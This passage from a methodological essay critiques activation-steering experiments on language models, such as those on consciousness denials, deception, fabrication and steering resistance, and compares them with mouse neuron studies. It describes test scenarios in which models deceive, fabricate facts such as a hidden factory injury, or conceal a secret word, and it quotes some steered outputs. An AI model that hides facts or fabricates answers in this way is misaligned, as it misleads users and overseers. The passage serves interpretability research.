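Berg and colleagues use "suppression" to mean adding a negative multiple of each feature's direction, which can do more than remove the feature's activity. The code for Goodfire's steering tool has two modes. The default adds a value to a feature's strength, and the other sets the strength to a chosen value. If a feature's strength is 0.6 on the tool's scale, adding −0.6 brings it to zero. If the strength is 0.2, the result is −0.4, and if the feature is inactive, the whole push is a new signal in the opposite direction.

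The argument about role-play depends on whether the features were active when the unsteered model denied being conscious. If they were, they may have helped produce the denials. If they were inactive, they cannot have done so, and the affirmative answers came from adding the reversed direction, as may have happened with the negatively clamped biology features. Berg and colleagues don't report how strongly the features are normally active after the self-referential prompt, or any test that sets them to zero. Zeroing would have been a simple way to distinguish the two cases, because it changes nothing when a feature is inactive.

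The tool makes this distinction easy to miss because a line in its code translates "off" into −0.3 instead of 0. Goodfire's documentation gives the typical range of values as −1 to 1, so a push of 0.6 is fairly large. The company has since deprecated the interface, according to a February 2026 update to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, so the experiment is now harder to repeat exactly.

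Another difficulty is that one of the two features with the largest effect is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". At −0.6 the model always answered yes, and at +0.6 it never did. If strengthening this feature made the model do what the label describes, the model should have hidden that it was an AI, perhaps by claiming to be aware, but it denied being conscious.

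Berg and colleagues would explain this by saying that the model is being deceptive when it denies having experience. But a feature's label may describe only the text on which the feature is active. With the deception features pushed up, one answer read, "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness." The features may just have introduced the topic of pretence, and a model steered towards that topic could describe its own awareness as a pretence without using any mechanism for lying.

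### Testing the denials without steering

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used a different method to test whether such denials are sincere. They asked eight models from three families whether they were sentient, then used classifiers on the models' activations to estimate which answer each model represented as true.

A classifier trained on ordinary questions might learn only to predict the model's next word. Kaiser and Enderby therefore included training examples in which they told the model to always answer yes or always answer no, whatever the truth. They also included questions about dangerous knowledge that models tend to deny having. On new questions of this kind, about fraud and hacking, their most reliable classifier indicated that many denials were untrue. It did not indicate that the models' denials of being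 sentient were untrue.

They also tried a self-referential prompt similar to the one Berg and colleagues used. These are the average probabilities of "yes" for Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of the steered model, on 51 questions about subjective experience:

| Subject of the question | Model, normal prompt | Model, self-referential prompt | Classifier, normal prompt | Classifier, self-referential prompt |
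|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Language models | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| The model itself | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The prompt made the model more likely to attribute experience to itself, which partly replicates the earlier result. But the model's answers about humans and about language models in general also moved towards 0.5, so some of the increase may be a general loss of certainty. Kaiser and Enderby found that a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states, accounted for most of the increase.

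The classifier's estimate for the model itself barely changed, which suggests that the prompt changed the answer without changing what the model represents as true. But its estimate for humans fell from 0.98 to 0.54, so the classifier may be unreliable after this prompt.

Kaiser and Enderby did not steer the models, so their results don't directly contradict the steering experiment. The results suggest that pushing deception features down may lead a model to represent itself as sentient, rather than stop it from lying about a belief it already had. Running their classifier during steering could test this. If the classifier indicated "no" before steering and "yes" afterwards, steering would have changed the belief as well as the answer.

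### Why opposite effects are common

Opposite effects from opposite pushes sound like strong evidence that a feature controls a behaviour, but a smooth response produces them for almost any direction. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the activation vector. Adding a small amount c of a direction d changes the score by approximately

E(c) ≈ c(g·d)

Subtracting the same amount changes it by −c(g·d). The two effects are opposite unless g·d is exactly zero, which almost never happens for a randomly chosen direction. As with the biology features, the useful comparison is with pushes of the same size along other directions.

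Berg and colleagues' experiment has no control with unrelated features. All six features it tested did push the answer the same way. If each independently had an even chance of going either way, they would all agree only 1 time in 32. But features with similar labels may have similar directions, in which case they are not six independent tests.

Random features would be a better control here than random directions. A feature's strength is normally zero or positive, so subtracting any feature might move the model away from its usual state and its usual denials. A control with random features would detect this, but random directions might not, because they have no natural sign.

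For large pushes, where gradients are unreliable, an experimenter can split the changes from the unsteered score into two parts:

directional part = [E(c) − E(−c)]/2

shared part = [E(c) + E(−c)]/2

The directional part changes sign when the push is reversed, while the shared part stays the same. The shared part is half of f(m + d) + f(m − d) − 2f(m), the quantity that measured the bend in the response to reflection, and it is zero in a linear system. In Berg and colleagues' dose curve, the changes at strength 0.6 are +55 points for the downward push and −20 for the upward one. The directional part is therefore 37.5 points and the shared part 17.5, so the effect is mostly directional.

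The model can also respond to steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE features to steer Llama 3.3 70B off topic. While the steering was still active, the model interrupted itself with remarks such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task 3.8% of the time. A short yes or no leaves less opportunity for this than a long answer, so the effect of steering may depend on the length of the answer.

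### A vector that increases fabrication in both directions

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a case where the shared part dominates as the push grows. Llama 3.1 70B received a fact and a reason to hide it. In one example, it had to compile a factory's safety logs, knowing that reporting an injury would bring heavy fines, and a user asked whether the injury had happened. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication and for coherence.

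Luikham obtained steering vectors by subtracting the model's average activations in honest cases from those in deceptive cases. One vector came from answers in which the model had deceived without an instruction to do so. The unsteered fabrication score was 6.2, and steering with this vector gave the following scores, with coherence in brackets:

| Size of push | Away from deception | Towards deception | Directional part | Shared part |
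|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 (100) | 28.5 (98) | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 20.4 (99) | 40.8 (95) | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 | 35.8 (80) | 47.8 (86) | 6.0 | 35.6 |

At a push of 1.5, fabrication rises sharply whichever way the vector points. An experimenter who tested only a push of 0.5 would miss this and conclude that the vector controls fabrication in both directions. With three strengths tested in each direction, the dose curve shows only roughly where the behaviour changes.

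Some of the effect shared by both directions comes from the limits of the scale. The score starts at 6.2 and cannot fall below zero, so a push away from deception can lower it by at most 6.2 points, while a push towards deception can raise it by more than 90. This could account for the asymmetry at a push of 0.5, but not for the score's rise to 20.4 at a push of 1 away from deception.

A strong push can make a model produce nonsense, which a rater might mistake for fabrication. Coherence scores help rule out this explanation at −1, where the score was 99 and the answers were still well formed. At −1.5 the score was 80, so the explanation is harder to rule out. When Luikham checked 120 of the ratings by hand, agreement on whether an answer was deceptive fell from about 87% at moderate strengths to 73% at the strongest. The automatic rater also gave damaged text higher coherence scores than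 the human rater did, averaging 50 compared with 24 among answers that the automatic rater scored below 90.

Six random vectors of the same size, also applied at −1, gave fabrication scores between 4.1 and 10.5, well below 20.4. The increase is therefore specific to this vector, even though the push is away from deception. One possible reason is that the difference between honest and deceptive activations also reflects other ways the two sets of answers differ. A small push may move the model towards honesty, while a larger one may carry it past the usual honest state into a region where those other differences matter more.

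Not all deception vectors have this problem. Three others, taken from the end of the prompt or from answers that followed an instruction to deceive, gave scores between 1.3 and 3.6 at −1. At −1.5, the scores for two of them rose above the unsteered score, but only to 9.1 and 10.9, which is within the range for random directions.

Luikham also tested random directions on the scenarios in which the unsteered model had fabricated an answer. Steering at −1 with the two vectors from the end of the prompt made 97% and 86% of these answers honest, but random vectors made 35% honest on average. Over all scenarios, random vectors barely changed the average fabrication score, so some honest answers must have become more deceptive as some deceptive ones became honest. Researchers who select only the deceptive cases miss the changes toward deception, which makes random steering appear to reduce deception.

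### Features chosen because steering them worked

Selecting features by their effect creates a similar problem. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) used transcoders to study Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it uses sparse features to reproduce an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

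The model received a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user then asked for the word. Lim and colleagues counted an answer as honest if it revealed the word and as deceptive otherwise. They looked for features connected to words such as "hidden" and "private", and kept a feature if steering it changed the outcome. This left 112 deception features.

They steered by adding or subtracting five times a feature's current strength x. The upward push therefore gives 6x and the downward one −4x, while an inactive feature stays at zero under both. They steered the ten features that occurred most often in their 100 prompts together:

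| Original answer | Changed by pushing down | Changed by pushing up |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100% became honest | 50% became honest |
| Honest | 0% became deceptive | 21% became deceptive |

For prompts that normally led to deceptive answers, pushing the features in either direction increased honesty. If the features simply controlled how deceptive the model was, pushing them up should have left these answers deceptive.

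The definition of honesty may explain part of this. The model has to follow the instruction in its prompt to hide the word, so any disturbance that makes it ignore the instruction but leaves it able to copy the word counts as a gain in honesty. Nonsense that doesn't contain the word counts as deception, so some of the 21% could be damaged text. Lim and colleagues report no coherence scores that would reveal this, and they tested only one strength.

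The way they selected the features also makes the success of steering less surprising. Suppose a strong push changes the outcome 35% of the time, whichever feature an experimenter chooses. An experimenter who tries 320 features once each and keeps those that work will keep about 112, even though none has a special role in deception. On new prompts, these features would again succeed about 35% of the time, no more often than the rejected ones.

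Lim and colleagues instead compared the ten most frequent features with random groups of ten from the rest of their list, using the same 100 prompts. The frequent features had significantly larger effects. Every feature on the list had already passed the steering test, so this is a demanding test of whether the ten matter more than other effective features, but it doesn't show that they matter more than unrelated features.

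There is better evidence that some features on the list matter more than others. Two of the ten, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had the most connections to the rest. Pushing only these two down made all the deceptive answers honest, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs from the other eight. Pushing them up made 17.3% of honest answers deceptive, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs. In both cases, pushing features down changed a much larger share of answers than pushing them up.

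### When a model's judgement changes but its behaviour does not

The choice of measurement can also determine whether steering looks symmetrical. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured the effects of the same vectors on Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. They gave the model a transcript of an honest conversation, steered its activations on the transcript, and asked it whether the assistant had been deceptive. They used the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to measure how the model judged the transcript. They also let the steered model write its own answers, which another language model rated for deception from 1 to 10.

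For each vector, a coefficient of 1 moved the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one. On the readout, 0 means no change and 1 means that honest transcripts score the same as deceptive ones normally do. In role-play scenarios that differed from the data used to find the vector, the vector from the difference of averages raised the readout by 0.349 at +2 and by 0.116 at −2, giving a U-shaped curve. Neither push changed the model's own answers much, and the average deception rating stayed within 1.3 points of its unsteered value of 6.7 for every vector and strength tested. Coherence ratings fell to 2.96 and 4.12 at the two extremes, so the strongest pushes damaged the text more than they changed its honesty.

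Bajwa and Poesio suggest that negative steering had irregular effects because all their steered examples started without the behaviour, so a negative push had nothing to remove. The same problem arises if the deception features were already inactive when Berg and colleagues pushed them down. Testing suppression requires examples in which the behaviour is present, such as Luikham's scenarios with fabricated answers.

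The two measurements can move in opposite directions. In a test of sycophancy, a user claiming to be a mathematics professor gave a wrong answer to a sum. At +1, one vector raised the sycophancy rating of the model's replies from about 1 to 9.42, but the readout fell by 0.92, as if the model had become less likely to identify sycophancy in a transcript. Coherence was only 4.17, so the high rating may partly reflect damaged replies.

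Berg and colleagues' question about consciousness asks the model for a judgement about itself, so it is more like the readout than the ratings of behaviour. Even a large and symmetrical change in that judgement does not show that the features control whether the model deceives. A more direct test would steer the same features in both directions while the model has a reason to hide a fact it knows, and check whether one direction makes it more honest and the other less honest while its answers remain coherent.

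## Driving a feature far above its normal range

The best-known example of feature steering used a much stronger push than Berg and colleagues did. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic fixed one SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Saturating a feature this way can show that activity along a direction can produce a behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour in some other way.

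### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The researchers clamped this feature at ten times its maximum activation at every token, including those where it was normally inactive.

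When asked about its physical form, the unmodified model usually replied that it had none because it was an AI. In Anthropic's summary of the work, the clamped model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". It also brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.

Other features had equally specific effects at lower multiples. With a feature for coding errors set to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it was given code with a real bug and produced the output that the corrected code would have produced. With a feature for addition set to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

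The researchers had labelled these features by the text that activates them, and the labels then predicted how steering would change the answers. General damage to the model would be unlikely to turn multiplication into addition, so the results are good evidence that the features are sufficient to cause these changes at these strengths.

### What the features do at ordinary strengths

An example from Anthropic shows how saturation can mislead. One feature is active when Claude reads a scam email, and Anthropic presumes that it helps the model recognise such emails and warn the user. When the researchers activated the feature strongly enough, the model wrote a scam email, which it normally refuses to do. If Anthropic is right about the feature's usual role, saturation produced almost the opposite behaviour.

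Anthropic nevertheless concluded from the steering results that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. That conclusion also needs evidence from features at ordinary strengths, which an appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports for two prompts. As in Guo, Li and Chen's tests, how active a feature was proved a poor guide to the effect of zeroing it. The correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.81 for an estimate of each feature's influence on the output.

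The label may also fit only the feature's strongest activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, points out that when the feature is at its median active strength, the text is irrelevant to the bridge according to the researchers' own ratings. The post estimates by eye that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. Clamping at ten times the maximum doesn't test the rest. The researchers had already argued that the largest activations influence behaviour most, so the label may still describe the feature's most important effects.

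*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and measured which of a driving model's SAE features responded. It then amplified each feature separately. Features that responded to the edits also tended to change braking in the expected direction when amplified. This agreement makes it more plausible that the features take part in ordinary braking. Zeroing them on the edited images would show how much of the braking depends on them.

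### Overwriting everything else

A very large push can change behaviour simply by making everything else in the residual stream relatively small. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a feature at its maximum adds 20 at right angles to it. Normalisation then rescales the combined vector to a fixed length:

| Feature strength | Length added | Remaining size of everything else after normalisation |
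|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 20 | 98% |
| 10 times the maximum | 200 | 45% |
| 100 times the maximum | 2,000 | 5% |

Driving a feature to ten times its maximum shrinks the rest of the residual stream by more than half, whatever the added direction represents. At 100 times the maximum, almost nothing else remains, which may help explain why the model then produces nonsense.

Adding a random direction of the same length shrinks the rest of the stream by almost the same amount, so the comparison used for the biology features works here too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered the language model OLMo towards or away from a kind of story event labelled SOCIAL. At the two highest of six strengths, a random direction lowered the SOCIAL score by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The chosen direction had a much larger effect. At the highest strength, the SOCIAL score was 33.9 points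 higher than with the random direction when steering towards SOCIAL, and 24.9 points lower when steering away. But the researchers used only one random direction, and others might have had larger effects.

Two directions of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a stricter control. Its steering vectors, computed from the difference between examples with and without a behaviour, increased the behaviour by 0.124 on the study's scale. Three kinds of control vector had effects near zero: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that changed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The study concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but it does not rule out other mechanisms for the behaviour.

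The scoring method can also penalise overwriting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the chosen concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, then take the harmonic mean of the three scores. A fluent essay about the bridge in reply to a request for a recipe might score 2, 0 and 2, which gives a harmonic mean of 0, compared with an ordinary average of 1.33. They also choose the steering strength on one half of the instructions and test it on the other half. On this benchmark, prompting steered two Gemma models better than SAE features did.

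### A specific effect that was not calibration

An effect that random features don't produce may still not be the one the experimenter wanted. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, studied a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that helps distinguish people, places and other entities the model knows from those it doesn't. Vicentino hoped to improve calibration, so that the model would answer when it knew enough and decline otherwise.

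The feature separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.814, where chance is 0.5. Steering with it had no effect on when the model refused. Vicentino then zeroed 200 features together, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than the effect of zeroing random sets of 200.

For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, while correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. The model was making things up more often. Someone who counted only refusals could mistake the rise in answered prompts, from 70% to 77%, for greater confidence about familiar subjects. The large effect came from zeroing, but answers also need to be checked for accuracy after saturation, which can make a model more willing to answer without making it more accurate.

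### Features that respond to the wording of reasoning

To find features involved in reasoning, researchers often compare step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and select the features whose activity differs most. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features track reasoning or only its typical wording. They examined the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

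The researchers first inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. In the main experiments, this raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a low threshold, but 23% to 66% rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For features that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples. It received the words and passages that most activated a feature and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

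- Text without reasoning that matched the hypothesis, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". This counted as a false positive if the feature reached more than half its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases of those passages that kept the reasoning but changed the style. These counted as false negatives if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum.

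The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three examples of each kind. Of the 248 features tested this way, none met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

This is strong evidence against the simple labels, but a determined search might also find three exceptions of each kind for a feature whose label is mostly accurate. Running the same search on a less disputed feature, such as one for a particular landmark, would show how often that happens. The results also do not settle whether reasoning is spread over many features.

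Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Training penalises an SAE for every active feature, so the SAE retains a signal concentrated in one direction more readily than an equally strong signal spread across many. In a simplified version of their model, the SAE subtracts 0.5 from the size of every component and discards any that fall below zero. Suppose a typical word such as "wait" contributes 4 along one direction, while the reasoning itself contributes 0.4 along each of 100 others. Both have a total squared size of 16. The SAE reduces the word's component to 3.5 but discards all of the reasoning's components, because each is smaller than 0.5.

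Steering can make a feature for wording look like a feature for reasoning. Boosting a "wait" feature may make the model write "wait" more often, so that its answers resemble careful reflection. Even a higher test score would not show that the feature is for reasoning. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that simple changes in wording can improve scores on such tests.

In a small experiment of their own, they pushed each of three top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B by twice its maximum. They tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

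| Feature pushed | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the push often kept the model from giving a usable answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these features are irrelevant to reasoning, and a rise in accuracy wouldn't have shown that they carry it out. Testing random pushes of the same size, and several smaller pushes along these features, would help separate a specific effect from general damage.

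### Ceilings and graded doses

A strong push can also hide differences between features. In this invented example, two features each make the model more likely to mention a bridge. Without steering, the log-odds of a mention are −4. Feature A adds 2 to the log-odds for every multiple of its maximum, and feature B adds 1.

| Strength, in multiples of the maximum | Mentions with A | Mentions with B |
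|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 12% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

An experimenter who tested only at ten times the maximum would conclude that A and B are equally effective. Testing at several strengths reveals the difference, and it also helps to use a score without a ceiling, such as a logit difference.

The response to graded doses is often irregular. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, raised features linked to wrong answers in two small Gemma 3 models by 1, 2 or 4 standard deviations. They measured the change in the logit difference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. When they intervened on the question or the answer options, the average size of the change rose from 0.164 at the lowest dose to 0.268 at the highest, whereas a linear response would have quadrupled it. Since a logit difference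 has no upper limit, the flattening must come from the model, not the score.

The effect grew steadily with the dose for only 51.8% of the pairs of features and prompts, though this is far more than the one in six expected if the three effects came in random order. The position of the intervention also mattered. At the final token of the prompt, intervening on randomly chosen active features changed the logit difference by 0.237 on average, compared with 0.154 for the selected features. These averages cover all the interventions, including zeroing and mean replacement.

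### Corrections during steering

Steering can also provoke a response that counteracts it. In work by McKenzie and colleagues, a steered Llama model sometimes interrupted itself to return to the question. They compared five models on 38 requests for explanations, boosting features unrelated to each request and adjusting the strength so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Gemma 2, restarted and improved in less than 1%. No model restarted in any of 7,892 unsteered answers. The models differ in training and design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size causes the difference.

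In one case, the researchers boosted a feature for body positions and asked Llama how to calculate probabilities. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying down, followed by a statement that this was a mistake and then a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Scoring only the whole answer would understate how strongly the feature had affected the model.

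McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that may help produce these corrections and whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Zeroing them lowered the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. On 20 new prompts, zeroing the 26 features reduced successful corrections by 30% to 45%. But about half of the 26 were equally or less active on off-topic text, so they don't look like a simple detector of digressions. Zeroing only the features that were more active on off-topic text had about the same effect as zeroing only those that were more active on on-topic text.

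Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so it does not have to detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved the answer in about 95% of those. In the matching steered runs, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved the answer in about half of those, so continued steering makes recovery harder.

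It is less clear how the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering continues. Steered text scored 8.7 on relevance on its own and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage that the researchers supplied. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because they define a successful correction as one that improved the answer but did not select the supplied passages this way. They do not claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

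Testing several steering strengths helps show where the model's corrections interfere with measuring a feature's effect. Successful corrections were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, because weaker steering left little to correct and stronger steering led to repetition. Separately scoring the text before the model's first restart would show the initial effect.

Keeping a feature within its observed range brings the experiment closer to the feature's normal role and makes an abnormal response less likely, provided that the value also suits the prompt. *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that single features need larger values because several related features are normally active together. It might therefore be fairer to raise the whole group to the values its members take on a real text about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the behaviour still appears, the group's ordinary activity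 is enough to produce it.

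## Exciting and silencing the same neurons

Experimenters can push an SAE feature below zero, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. The closest equivalent in a brain is to excite one type of neuron on some trials and silence it on others. If the neurons control something, the two manipulations should have opposite effects. *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons* (Phillips and Hasenstaub, 2016) tested this assumption in the auditory cortex of mice. Silencing two types of neuron suggested that they do different jobs, but exciting them suggested that they do the same job.

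### Two types of inhibitory neuron

Both types are interneurons, which inhibit nearby neurons, and one type contains the molecule somatostatin while the other contains parvalbumin. Phillips and Hasenstaub bred mice in which one of the two types carried a light-sensitive protein. Green light silenced the interneurons in some mice, and blue light excited them in others. Electrodes recorded from single neurons while the awake mice listened to tones of different frequencies, with the light on in randomly chosen trials. Silencing the interneurons typically raised the firing of other neurons to about 150% of normal, and exciting the interneurons lowered it to about 50%.

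A neuron's tuning curve is its firing rate at each tone frequency. To describe how the light changed this curve, the researchers plotted the rate with light against the normal rate, with one point per tone, and fitted a straight line:

rate with light = slope × normal rate + intercept

Suppose a neuron normally fires 20 spikes per second to its preferred tone and 5 to a distant one. If the light raises these rates to 40 and 10, the slope is 2 and the intercept is 0. The neuron's gain has doubled, but it still fires four times as much to its preferred tone. If the light instead raises the original rates to 30 and 15, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 10. The neuron now fires only twice as much to its preferred tone, so its tuning is weaker.

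Silencing somatostatin neurons had the larger effect on gain, and silencing parvalbumin neurons added more firing that did not depend on the tone. A neuron's spike count gave more information about which tone had played when the researchers silenced somatostatin neurons, and less when they silenced parvalbumin neurons. The table gives the p-value for each difference between the two types, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both types had the same effect.

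| Measure | Difference when silenced | Difference when excited |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (gain) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.68 |
| Intercept (tuning) | p = 0.00015 | p = 0.77 |
| Information per trial | p = 0.000007 | p = 0.85 |

A high p-value doesn't prove that two effects are equal, but a shortage of data is unlikely to explain this one, because the researchers analysed more neurons for excitation (116) than for silencing (85). The differences under silencing also remained when they compared only neurons whose firing had risen by similar amounts.

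The two manipulations had opposite effects on some measures. Silencing either type made most neurons fire more and lowered the information carried by each spike, while exciting either type did the reverse. An experimenter who checked only these measures would have found the expected symmetry and missed the conflicting results on how the two types differ.

### How a threshold can hide the difference

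Phillips and Hasenstaub built a simple network model to explain the disagreement. In the model, 101 input neurons, each preferring a different tone, excite one downstream neuron. The strongest connections come from inputs that prefer the same tone as the downstream neuron. Interneurons can divide the inputs' activity or subtract from it, but no input's activity can fall below zero, as in a ReLU neuron.

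A smaller invented version with three inputs shows why the floor matters. Each input fires 10 above its baseline to its own preferred tone and stays at baseline for the other two tones. The downstream neuron prefers the middle tone, so it counts the middle input twice and the others once. Suppose the interneurons work purely by subtraction. Silencing them adds 3 to every input, and exciting them subtracts 3. The table shows the downstream neuron's total input for the middle tone, followed by that for either of the others:

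| Baseline of the inputs | Normal | Interneurons silenced | Interneurons excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 and 22 | 44 and 34 | 20 and 10 |
| 0 | 20 and 10 | 32 and 22 | 14 and 7 |

With a baseline of 3, silencing adds 12 for every tone and excitation subtracts 12, so the two results agree. With a baseline of 0, silencing still adds 12, but excitation can lower only the one active input. Excitation then reduces the totals from 20 to 14 and from 10 to 7. Both drops are exactly 30%, so an experimenter could not tell these subtractive interneurons from a type that divides.

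Stronger light causes the same problem at a higher baseline. If excitation subtracts 5 instead of 3 from inputs with a baseline of 3, the totals become 16 and 8, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. Silencing can also become unreliable when the inputs are normally well below their firing threshold, because some of the added drive only brings them up to the threshold and has no effect on their firing.

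The model shows that the floor could have hidden the difference, but not that it did. The researchers excluded tones at which the recorded neuron was silent and neurons that the light suppressed by more than 80%. These exclusions deal with the floor in the recorded neuron but not in the neurons that supply its input. The model also has no feedback connections, which are common in cortex.

Recordings from the interneurons suggest another explanation, which is that silencing and exciting act largely on different cells, even though both target the same genetic type. Phillips and Hasenstaub identified 51 probable interneurons by their response to the blue light. Eight fired fewer than 5 spikes per second during the tones, but the light often drove them above 30. Silencing such a neuron removes at most 5 spikes per second, while exciting it can add 25 or more.

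Steady excitation also erases differences in timing. Earlier work had found that parvalbumin neurons respond quickly to a broad set of tones, and somatostatin neurons more slowly to a narrower set. Under constant light, both types fire throughout the trial, whichever tone is playing.

Phillips and Hasenstaub conclude that exciting interneurons is more likely than silencing them to obscure their normal function. This may not hold for other kinds of neuron. When Otchy and colleagues silenced the brain area Nif in zebra finches, the birds' song broke down, even though Nif is not essential for it.

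### Posture neurons in standing and walking mice

The activity of a group of neurons can also change with what the animal is doing, which could change whether exciting or silencing them has the larger effect. Zelenin, Lyalka and colleagues (2025), in *Role of CaMKIIa reticular neurons of caudal medulla in control of posture*, studied a population of neurons on the left and right sides of the brainstem that helps a mouse keep its body upright. In some mice, they gave the neurons on one side a receptor that let a drug excite them, and in other mice, one that let a drug silence them.

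Mice leaned towards the excited side or away from the silenced side. On a tilting platform, they actively defended the new posture, as if it had become their normal one. The table compares the sizes of the average changes, which were in opposite directions for the two manipulations:

| Measure | Exciting one side | Silencing one side |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk tilt, standing | 32° | 13° |
| Difference in hind leg extension, standing | 0.25 | 0.07 |
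| Sideways position of hind legs, standing | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Sideways position of hind legs, walking | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Sideways shift of the spine, walking | 5.6 points | 5.5 points |

Zelenin and colleagues write that silencing the neurons in standing mice had effects almost four times smaller than exciting them. That fits leg extension, where the ratio was 3.6, but the trunk tilted only about 2.5 times as far under excitation as under silencing.

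In walking mice, they report that the pattern reversed, because silencing shifted the spine significantly (p = 0.0013) but excitation did not (p = 0.16). However, the average shifts were nearly the same size. Excitation affected some of the five mice strongly and others hardly at all, which made its average less certain. The results therefore show that excitation no longer had the larger effect during walking, but they are only weak evidence that silencing did.

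Zelenin and colleagues explain the change by the neurons' baseline activity. A quiet neuron has little activity to lose, and a busy one has little room to rise. Suppose each half of the population can fire at any rate from 0 to 100, and the mouse leans in proportion to the difference between the halves:

| Normal rate on both sides | Difference after exciting one side to 100 | Difference after silencing one side |
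|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 |

The neurons' role is the same in all three rows, but the ratio of the excitation effect to the silencing effect ranges from 4 to 1/4. If b is the normal firing rate and A the maximum, this ratio is (A − b)/b. The ratio of 2.5 for trunk tilt therefore implies a normal rate of about 29% of the maximum, and the roughly equal effects in the walking mice imply about half.

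These figures are only illustrative, because nobody recorded the neurons' activity. Zelenin and colleagues inferred the baselines from the behaviour that the baselines are supposed to explain. They also don't know whether the drug drove the neurons to their limits or left them able to respond to other inputs. The excitatory receptor might be more effective than the inhibitory one, which would explain the results in standing mice without any difference in baseline, but not why the results changed when the mice walked. Recording the same neurons during standing and walking would show whether their activity rises as the explanation requires.

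Exciting a broad group of neurons can hide what a smaller group within it does. Most of the posture neurons use the transmitter glutamate, but when the researchers excited glutamate neurons of all kinds in the same area, the mice bent their bodies sideways and walked in circles. The lean was no longer visible, probably because the other neurons had stronger effects.

### Stimulation that works like a lesion

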